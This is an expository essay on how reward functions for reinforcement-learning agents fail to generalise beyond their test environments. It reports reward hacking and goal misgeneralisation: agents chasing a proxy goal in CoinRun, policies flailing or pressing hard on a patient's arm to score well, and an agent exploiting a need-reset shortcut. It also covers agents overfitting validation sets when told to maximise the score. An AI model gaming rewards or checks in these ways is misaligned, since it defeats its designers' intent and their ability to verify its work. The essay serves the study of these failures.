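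An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. In one of the two approximations, the robot instead works out the route that her reward produces in training and treats it as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If it maximises its average expectation and the plausible lava weights are centred on zero, it will walk straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it plan for the worst case. It draws a sample $W$ of plausible weights and chooses

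$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_t \min_{w \in W} w^\top \phi(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the square it occupies at step $t$. A lava square then counts as badly as the most pessimistic weights in the sample make it. The "worst case" also needs a reference point, and the method worked best when they set the average features of the training route to zero, so that the robot's default was to look for something similar.

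In the simple versions of Lavaland, this robot reliably avoided both the lava and the squares where the sensors disagreed, whereas a robot that took the written reward literally often entered them. The researchers also replaced the terrain features with 50 raw numbers per square. The method still worked about as well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it as target.

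These results depend on strong assumptions. The robot has to know which environments Alice had in mind, some weighting of its features has to come close to what she wants, and her mistakes can't be systematic. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit, the robot's caution is also indiscriminate, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. I would draw little confidence about real robots from Lavaland, but its logic doesn't depend on the robot.

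Whether the leftover uncertainty matters depends on where the robot will work. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake in one kitchen. If it will only bake there, any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. But a different kitchen may offer options the first one lacked, and two rewards that led to identical behaviour in the first kitchen may lead to different behaviour in the second.

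The same ambiguity affects language models. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two rewards may produce identical outputs in training but encourage very different behaviour when conditions change, and it recommends estimating a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, did this for a model trained to be less toxic. They inferred the range from pairs of outputs, one from before training and one from after, and took a shrinking range as a sign that the ambiguity was falling.

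That measure can mislead here because it adds up the uncertainty over all the weights, so the total can fall while one weight remains as uncertain as it was at the start. The approximation also treats the weights as independent of each other. If two sensors always agree, the data determine only the sum of their weights, but the approximation would give each weight a low uncertainty.

### Writing one reward per environment

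*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same reasoning to make rewards easier to write. Designers usually adjust one reward until it works in every training environment, but a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In this method, the designer instead writes a separate reward for each environment. The program treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward, multiplies the probabilities together to get a distribution over possible true rewards, and plans with the average of that distribution.

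Thirty people tried both methods on five grid maps, and sixty tried them on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants set the weights with sliders to reproduce a route shown on the screen. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it easier. However, they always knew what the right behaviour looked like, and real designers may not.

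In a follow-up study, Ratner and colleagues estimated how many rewards would produce the desired route on each map. People wrote rewards faster for maps where many rewards would work, but the rewards they wrote did worse on new maps. Regret was highest when many rewards worked on each map and many of those also worked on all five, and lowest when both numbers were small. Passing a test that many rewards would pass rules out few alternatives, so it is weak evidence that the reward is right. The study used only one set of five maps for each of the four combinations of large and small numbers, so other features of those maps may account for some of the difference.

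### A learned reward that was right for the wrong reason

Alice knows which features her reward uses, but when a neural network learns a reward from examples, nobody may know which features it uses. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners and 0 otherwise. The network's predictions closely matched the true reward.

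Michaud and colleagues then looked at which pixels affected the network's output, and suspected that it was following a different rule, which was to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. The two rules agree in the original grid because the agent covers the block when it reaches it. To test which rule the network was following, the researchers edited the images. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward of nearly 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it gave nearly 0 to an agent that had just reached one of the two, and with many goals its output was negative.

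But an agent trained on this faulty reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal now earned about 0, while every other step earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best option. A designer who judged the reward by the agent's behaviour would have counted the second grid as another success. Michaud and colleagues describe a third grid, which they didn't build, containing an object that removes all the goals. An agent following the faulty reward would go straight to that object and earn nothing by the true reward.

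### The coin at the end of the level

Training can leave the same ambiguity even when the reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The layouts, enemies and hazards varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level. When they later moved the coin to a random place, the agent kept running to the end of each level.

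Someone who saw only the test score could have mistaken the failure for partial success. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, the agent got the moved coin on 59.13 percent of 50,000 new levels, only slightly more often than a program that moved and jumped to the right at random, which got it on 55.50 percent. They then used their own method to produce two candidate rewards, which turned out to correspond to reaching the end and getting the coin. After a person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent trained further on the chosen reward, it got the coin on 71.70 percent of levels. The person's choice supplied information missing from the original levels.

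More than two goals were consistent with the agent's training. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end of the level" had also been indistinguishable, and different parts of the same network had learned different ones. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, but the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

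Designers cannot easily predict which candidate an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each with 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some attraction to features of the first. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, but a designer who hopes training will favour the intended goal would need to know a lot about the particular agent and its history.

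### What has to vary

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, we can say exactly what a suite leaves open. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference in features between two routes on the same map. The reward prefers the first route if $w^\top \Delta\phi > 0$. Now suppose that the proxy's weights differ from the true ones by some vector $v$. If

$$v^\top \Delta\phi = 0$$

for every pair of routes on every map in the suite, then the proxy and the true objective rank all those routes identically, and no result from the suite can reveal the error. If there are $d$ features and the suite contains $r$ linearly independent differences, there are $d - r$ independent ways for the proxy to be wrong without anyone noticing.

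In the first version of Lavaland, there are four terrain features and $r$ is at most 3 without lava, which leaves at least one hidden error. With two sensors there are six features and $r$ is again at most 3, which leaves at least three. Adding a thousand similar maps doesn't change $r$, but adding one in which the features vary in a new way can raise it. How much a suite should reassure us therefore depends on how many of the features that could matter vary independently across it, and more environments help only if they increase that number. Even $r$ overstates what the tests reveal, because a tester usually sees only the route the robot took and not how it ranked the others.

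The features also have to vary among the choices within an environment. If half the maps are rainy and half are dry, but the robot can't affect the weather, then every route on a given map has the same amount of rain. The tests therefore can't reveal whether the proxy wrongly rewards rain, an error that would matter only where the robot could affect how much rain it encounters. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved more generally that if some part of the situation changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, then optimal behaviour in any number of environments is not enough to determine the reward.

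In other cases very few environments are enough. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proved that optimal behaviour in two suitably different environments determines the reward, up to adding a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a checkable condition, and found that two versions of a 100-square grid met it when they differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray. This doesn't contradict Lavaland, because the proof assumes that the observer knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. It also assumes that every environment has the same situations and actions, so lava would already have to be on the grid.

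Rolland and colleagues also proved that any reward that fits the observed behaviour in two environments will produce optimal behaviour in a third if, and only if, observing an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid with wind, they found that observing experts under different wind patterns stopped adding information after the fourth pattern. The observations still did not fully determine the reward, but the inferred reward produced optimal behaviour under new wind patterns. Success under these further patterns therefore added no evidence about the reward.

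### Whether broad suites separate features by accident

One reply is that designers don't need to plan any of this, because a broad enough suite will separate most features by chance. If two features each appear in half of all environments, independently of each other, the chance that they match in every one of 20 environments is less than one in a million.

A small quirk of timing can separate a game's score display from the reward. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games, with the score visible on the screen. In Seaquest, the displayed score changes at the moment the player earns points, and the network relied mainly on the display. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, so it was no use for predicting the reward, and the network mostly followed the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest network's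 output became much noisier, while the Breakout network's output was unaffected.

Langosco and colleagues' results also give the reply some support. When 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed it far less often in the test, and raising the share further helped more. But the researchers placed those coins deliberately. The program that built the original 100,000 levels always put the coin at the end, so another 100,000 would have had it there too. Similarly, lava is missing from Alice's maps because she didn't think of it. The one-in-a-million calculation applies only if the two features vary independently.

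Rare accidents may not be enough either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that separated the true goal from a proxy goal, in three simple maze games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the agent learned the true goal reliably only above a certain share:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels needed |
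|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ordinary training maximises average reward across levels. If the total reward on a level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on most levels and at most 1 on each level that separates the proxy goal from the true one. When 1 percent of levels separate the goals, the agent's average is at most 0.01 below the best possible, and training may stop before removing a loss that small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this outcome is possible whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, and their experiments show that it happens in practice.

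A tester can find a flaw with far fewer levels that happen to separate the proxy from the intended goal than an agent needs to learn the difference in training. If 0.1 percent of 100,000 levels separate the two, the average score falls by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent does the wrong thing in 100 levels. A tester who reads only the average will probably miss these failures, but should find them by looking at the lowest-scoring levels.

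That works only if the tester can tell which levels are the worst. In these maze games and in CoinRun, the reward is correct, so a low score identifies them. With a faulty reward like the boat's, the worst levels may have the highest scores.

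## How rewards come to fit the tests used to design them

A designer who sees the boat circling on one of 20 courses will usually change the reward and train again. If the new reward produces good racing on all 20, the test suite has been useful. But the designer would have kept changing the reward until the boat raced well on all 20, so the result is much weaker evidence about a twenty-first course than if the original reward had passed unchanged.

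### Revising a reward by trial and error

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, described the usual procedure. The designer:

1. writes a reward, often a weighted sum of features such as progress and collisions
2. trains a system on it
3. watches what the system does
4. changes the weights or the features to correct whatever went wrong
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the behaviour is satisfactory.

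Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars. For eight of these, the authors told them how they had designed their rewards, and all had worked in roughly this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 24 practitioners, 92 percent of whom said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

Knox and colleagues object to only some of this. Watching a system can teach designers something about what they want, and they should correct the reward to match. Designers can also reasonably tune a shaping reward if they keep it separate from the reward that defines the task. The danger comes when designers tune the reward in one context and use it in others. Even the length of training may differ, because designers probably train longer on the final reward than on earlier versions.

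Suppose the boat circles on some courses in the suite, and on all of those the targets reappear after four seconds. One designer switches to rewarding laps instead of targets. Another still rewards hitting targets, but gives nothing for hitting the same one twice within five seconds. With either reward, the boat now races on all 20 courses, but the second designer's boat may circle again on a new course where targets take six seconds to reappear. How a designer arrived at the final reward is some evidence about this risk. I would trust a reward more if one simple change had fixed every course than if each course had needed a separate change.

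### What it means to overfit a reward

Statisticians say that a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it at the expense of new data. Booth and colleagues extended the idea to rewards. They define a learning context as a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment taken together. Let $M(\tau)$ be the true score of an episode $\tau$, and let $\pi_{r,D}$ be the policy that results from training on reward $r$ in a set of contexts $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the contexts $D_1$, drawn from a wider population $D$, if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

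$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)].$$

For example, the patched target reward might average 4.0 laps on the suite and 3.2 on all courses, while the lap reward averages 3.9 on both. The patched reward is then overfit, and a designer who looked only at the suite would choose it. A reward that does badly everywhere is not overfit. The definition sets no minimum for the gap on the suite or the gap on all courses, so it covers trivial cases as well as serious ones.

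### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The true objective is to maximize the number of steps, out of 200 in an episode, when the agent isn't hungry.

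A reward in this grid consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers took each number from a list of nine values and discarded rewards that plainly favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by the share of training time the agents spent not hungry.

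They then ranked the rewards again after changing either the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, or the discount factor, which controls how much the agent values later rewards. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two rewards picked at random kept the same order 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

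Some of the reshuffling may be noise, since rewards of nearly equal quality would change places even if the researchers repeated the same experiment. But some differences were large and real. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on one reward averaged about 94,000 training steps not hungry when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards and found tau values between −0.08 and 0.25. The most striking reward scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When they ran that comparison 30 more times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but had roughly halved, probably because they had picked this reward for its extreme result. A designer who keeps the best-scoring of several rewards should likewise expect it to score lower when tested again.

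In the second part of the study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings for the same task. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Nearly all (97 percent) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true objective.

Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, and found that 15 of them (68 percent) had overfit their rewards. They counted a final reward as overfit if one of the person's earlier rewards beat it by a set margin with any of three standard algorithms. This test counts overfitting readily, because one such result is enough. It also ignores the algorithm the person had chosen, although the task was to find a reward and an algorithm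 that worked well together. Still, some of the losses were very large. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the standard algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

Of the 30 participants, 53 percent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in some layout even a perfect learner would have fallen short of the best possible result on the true objective. The finding that bears most directly on new environments is that 25 of the 30 rewards were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

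One of the rewards that failed gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. In the smaller of the two grids, the shortest walk between food and water takes three steps, with about a 27 percent chance of becoming thirsty on the way, and the longest takes nine, with about a 61 percent chance. When the food was that far away, the agent got more reward by staying by the water and collecting 0.5 at every step than by walking to the food. The layout changed each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who trained four agents saw at most four of the 12 possible layouts.

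Too few tests can't be the whole explanation, though. Booth and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how participants thought about rewards. Most (83 percent) chose numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Someone who overlooked this could have found the mistake on paper, without running more tests.

The study varied algorithms and settings far more than environments. It used a single task, and its environments differed only in grid size and the positions of food and water. It is good evidence that a reward can fit the method used to train on it, but it doesn't show how often a reward tuned in 20 varied environments fails in the next one.

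### A searched reward meets a new action

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a program to tune a reward and tested the result in a new environment. The agents had to solve small door-and-key puzzles. Each candidate reward gave the agent four "needs", which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door. The agent earned reward as these needs fell, in addition to the reward for solving the puzzle. Two search methods tried 120 candidates each on two puzzles, and Metoyer scored every candidate by the agents' average success rate during training.

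The three best candidates from the more sophisticated method scored between 0.68 and 0.71 in the search. On the same puzzles with fresh random seeds, they scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Choosing candidates by noisy scores would explain the drop, but the three best candidates from plain random search rose in the same check, so Metoyer doesn't treat that explanation as settled.

The reward finally chosen from the sophisticated search did help on a third puzzle that had played no part in the search. Agents trained on it averaged 0.457, against 0.004 with the puzzle's own reward and 0.064 with a simple novelty bonus. (They reliably solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, while a reward written with knowledge of the important events succeeded in all 20.)

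Metoyer then returned to one of the original puzzles and added an action that set all four needs to zero. Taking this action once at the start of an episode earned the maximum possible added reward. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved in a separate set of runs with no added reward. The reward had transferred to a new puzzle but failed on an old one when a new action was available. Metoyer concludes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains."

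### Language models that write rewards

Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing ways of organising the process. Typically, a model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as short programs. The system checks that the programs run, trains a policy on each, evaluates the policies, keeps the best reward and gives the model feedback for the next round.

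In one round on a button-pressing task, for example, a model wrote eight rewards. The best produced a policy that pressed the button in 89 percent of attempts, and the worst one that never did. The system kept the best reward and gave the model data on how each of that reward's components, such as reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised the reward.

Some methods choose between rewards using the benchmark's measure of success or the reward supplied with the task, which the researchers call the reference reward. Others have no access to either and use a model to judge images of the behaviour.

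The researchers tested 30 choices in how to run the loop, on nine simulated robot tasks. Most had no clear benefit, including many that they had proposed themselves. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the model summarised feedback
- selecting rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work.

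This is a warning about transfer in its own right, since several of the choices that failed to help had come from published methods.

The researchers then built a recipe by trying 24 configurations on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They made a second version by changing only the signal used to rank rewards. Across all 21 tasks in the comparison, the two versions came first and second against six published methods. The ranking held when the researchers left out the four tuning tasks, and when they left out all seven tasks used at any point in development.

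That is evidence that something tuned on a few tasks can work on many. But only the procedure for designing rewards transferred. On each new task, the system wrote new rewards, trained on them and revised them using feedback from that task. Nobody took a reward tuned on four tasks and used it unchanged on a fifth, which is what designers do when they release a system.

Revision also did not generally make the rewards more like the reference rewards. The researchers measured the distance between the two for four published methods on ten Meta-World tasks, over five rounds. The distance fell significantly in 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. This is not necessarily a fault, because a reward can differ from the reference and still produce good behaviour. But rising scores were not a sign that the search was recovering the rewards the benchmark's designers had written.

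To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two people rated 257 video clips for whether the policy had completed the task. They also rated most of the clips for whether the behaviour looked natural. The agreement between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores varied widely:

| Tasks | Rank correlation between human and benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 |
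| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robots that care for people) | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. The walkers and crawlers moved forward by flailing. To check that this was not caused only by training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. On Assistax, one policy scored well at scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

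Both raters helped write the paper. They didn't know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the study's purpose. Low agreement between raters and a benchmark also doesn't always mean the benchmark is wrong. In the Assistax clips, people often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, and they rated completion higher than the benchmark did. The HumanoidBench correlation is based on only two tasks. But two raters are probably enough to establish that hopping backwards is not walking, and the hand-written policies show directly that the reference reward has a flaw. A method that uses that reference to select rewards will tend to reproduce the flaw, however many rewards it tries.

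### Keeping some environments back

The usual remedy is to test the finished reward in held-out environments, which played no part in choosing or tuning it. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used three groups of environments. An agent learned in the training environments, a search program adjusted the agent's reward to raise its score in the validation environments, and the researchers measured the result in test environments with different physics. On simulated robot-control tasks, the tuned reward led to better results in the test environments than ordinary training did. Only the test environments were held out, because the search had fitted the reward to the validation environments, even though the agent never trained in them.

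A held-out environment gives independent evidence only about what differs between it and the rest. Metoyer's third puzzle had no reset action, so success there could not reveal the problem. A scoring flaw can also affect every group. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) studied programs that automatically improve the harness, the code and instructions around a language model. In one case the gains carried over almost fully to held-out tasks, apparently because a stronger model had written knowledge of that benchmark into the harness. Similarly, holding out some of the HumanoidBench tasks would not help a designer who scored them all with rewards that give credit for hopping backwards.

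### How repeated looks use up a held-out set

Suppose the designer tries the finished reward on five held-out courses, finds the boat circling on one, and changes the reward. Those five courses are now part of the design process, so a good result on them is no longer independent evidence. Even a designer who never watches the boat can fit the reward to those courses by keeping whichever changes raise the held-out score.

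Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analysed the general problem of reusing held-out data. A held-out set gives a valid estimate as long as the candidate being tested is independent of it. If a designer fixes a list of candidates in advance and tests them all, ordinary statistics can correct for the number of tests. Correction is harder when each result influences the next candidate, because the later candidates then depend on chance features of that set.

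Their remedy is to reveal less about the held-out results. A method called Thresholdout tells the analyst only that the held-out result agrees with the training result or, if it doesn't, gives the held-out result with random noise added. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can depend on any single example. A second method, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether accuracy on the held-out set reaches a certain level. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers, since $k$ yes-or-no answers can form at most $2^k$ sequences. Ten answers can lead a designer to at most 1,024 different rewards, and the designer can allow for having chosen among that many. Ten videos of the boat on the held-out courses could lead the designer to vastly more.

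In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a prediction method tuned on a small set of AI models came to fit them almost perfectly without getting better at predicting a new one. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. It had results from six models and revised its method over 34 candidates, seeing only the prediction error on those six. That error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model that the agent never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

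Larger test sets are much harder to overfit through repeated use. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw their scores on a validation set, and these stayed close to their scores on a hidden set throughout. Agents that were told only whether each attempt beat the previous best did about as well or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found little overfitting of this kind in heavily reused image benchmarks and in over 100 machine-learning competitions.

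Their explanation is that good strategies are simple. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent could roughly match a result from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or fragments of words), which is too short to include many details specific to a validation set. This protection disappeared when they gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

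In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies types of forest, and each change was kept or rejected based on its results on a fixed set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under the worst selection rule tested, 20.7 percent of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Under the paper's own rule, the model learned only whether each change was accepted, and the evidence required grew stronger as the search went on. This rule accepted no false improvements in 60 runs. But with 2,000 examples it raised accuracy by 7.02 percentage points, while a rule that simply took the best-scoring change raised it by 7.04, so the false improvements had done little lasting harm.

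None of these three experiments involved environments for a reinforcement-learning agent, and scale matters when applying their results to one. The validation sets that stayed reliable under reuse had at least 5,000 examples, while the set that did not had six models. A suite of 20 held-out courses is much closer in size to the set of six. Running 1,000 episodes on each course doesn't change that, because the designer wants to know about new courses and has still seen only 20.

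A designer with so few test courses should settle on the reward before looking at them, and any course that prompts a revision should then count as part of the design suite. Replacing it with a new course makes the test independent again, but a course from the same generator will still share whatever that generator never varies, such as the coin's position at the end of every CoinRun level.

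## What a count of successes can prove

Suppose a designer settles on a reward, then tries it in 54 environments that played no part in choosing it, and gets good behaviour in every one. The number 54 matches the curiosity suite, but that suite's record was not perfect. A perfect record puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and how low that limit is depends heavily on how the designer picked the reward and the environments.

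### From 54 passes to an upper bound

In the most favourable case, the designer drew the 54 environments independently and at random from the population of interest, and can always recognise bad behaviour. If the failure rate is $p$, each environment passes with probability $1-p$, and all 54 pass with probability $(1-p)^{54}$. That is 58 percent if the failure rate is 1 percent, 6 percent if it is 5 percent, and 0.3 percent if it is 10 percent. A perfect record would therefore be very surprising if the failure rate were 10 percent, but not if it were 1 percent.

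By convention, statisticians rule out the failure rates that would produce a perfect record less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is where

$$(1-p)^{54} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/54} \approx 0.054.$$

The designer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5.4 percent. Here, 95 percent confidence means that a designer who always calculates limits this way will set them too low at most one time in 20, not that this particular reward has a 95 percent probability of meeting the limit.

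The bound is about $3/n$, because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$ for small $p$, and $\ln 20$ is close to 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations. For 54 environments, the rule gives a bound of 5.6 percent.

Researchers often estimate their uncertainty from the spread of their results, but 54 identical results have no spread, so this method gives an interval from 0 to 0. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) criticises this practice and recommends the exact calculation, since no finite test can establish that an error rate is zero.

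The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record, and the real rate can be far lower. Even a flawless reward gets a bound of 5.4 percent. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

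The bound also depends on what the designer would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harmful effects when they report finding none. If the designer's checks catch only half of all failures, then 54 passes limit the rate of detectable failures to 5.4 percent and the true failure rate to 10.8 percent. If the checks can't detect a kind of failure, as with sycophancy in OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, the passes put no limit on how often it occurs.

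### What to expect of the next environment

A designer may want to know how likely the next environment is to fail, and not just the worst rate that remains plausible. That requires a prior, meaning a judgement of how likely each failure rate was before the tests. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that all failure rates from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely. After $n$ passes and no failures, Bayes' rule turns this flat prior into the density $(n+1)(1-p)^n$, and the chance that the next environment fails is its average:

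$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{56} \approx 1.8\%.$$

This is an odd prior for a reward that someone designed with care. It implies that, before any tests, the designer expected half of all environments to fail. It also gives zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose the designer thought there was an even chance that the reward was flawless, and used Laplace's flat prior only for the case where it wasn't. After 54 passes, the probability that the reward has any flaw is 1/56. The chance that the next environment fails is 1/56 × 1/56, or about 0.03 percent, which is 1/56 of Laplace's figure from the same record.

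*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failures have been observed. It recommends putting all available information into the prior, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision.

For a reward, the most useful information may be a list of specific ways in which it could be wrong. Suppose the designer starts with three hypotheses:

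| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Chance of 54 passes | Probability after 54 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 60% | 100% | 74.8% |
| A flaw that shows in 5% of environments | 20% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| A flaw that shows in 0.1% of environments | 20% | 94.7% | 23.6% |

The 54 passes make the common flaw about 16 times less likely relative to no flaw. They make the rare flaw only 1.06 times less likely relative to no flaw, and its overall probability rises because the common flaw's probability falls so much. It would take about 2,770 passes to provide as much evidence against the rare flaw as 54 provide against the common one. No number of passes is evidence against a flaw that never shows in the sampled population, as in Lavaland.

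### When the reward is the best of many

All of this assumes that the designer fixed the reward before seeing the results. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards in Hungry Thirsty. Suppose the designer tried that many on the same 54 environments and kept one that passed them all. If every candidate had a 10 percent failure rate, each would have a 0.3 percent chance of passing all 54, and about 18 would probably do so by luck.

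Langford describes a correction known as the Occam's razor bound. The designer accepts a 5 percent risk of claiming too low a failure rate and divides that risk among the candidates. The chance that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the total risk stays within 5 percent. Each of the 5,196 rewards gets an equal share, and the bound becomes

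$$1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{5196}\right)^{1/54} \approx 0.19.$$

The designer can now claim only that the failure rate is below about 19 percent. Lowering that bound back to 5.4 percent would take 209 environments. This is less than four times as many as before, even though the designer is choosing among thousands of rewards, because the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

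The shares need not be equal. A designer who expects one simple reward to do well could give it a tenth of the risk, and if that reward then passed all 54 environments, its bound would be 9.3 percent. The designer has to set the shares before seeing the results, or the correction won't work.

The count of candidates includes every reward the designer might have kept, even those that failed. If the designer learns only ten yes-or-no answers about the suite, they can choose among at most 1,024 rewards, and the bound is about 17 percent. The correction can be too harsh, because many of the 5,196 rewards may produce much the same behaviour, leaving fewer than 5,196 separate chances to succeed by luck. If all the candidates behaved identically, the uncorrected bound would be right, as Langford notes. A designer who tests the chosen reward in 54 fresh environments needs no correction, however they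 chose it.

### When environments come in families

Suppose next that the designer fixed the reward in advance, but that the 54 environments are nine variations on each of six games. Variations on one game will tend to pass or fail together, so the ninth adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such similarity increases the variance of an average. For families of $m$ members whose results have correlation $\rho$, it is

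$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 8 \times 0.5 = 5$$

if the correlation is 0.5. The 54 environments are then worth about 54/5 = 10.8 independent ones, and the bound rises to $1 - 0.05^{1/10.8}$, or about 24 percent.

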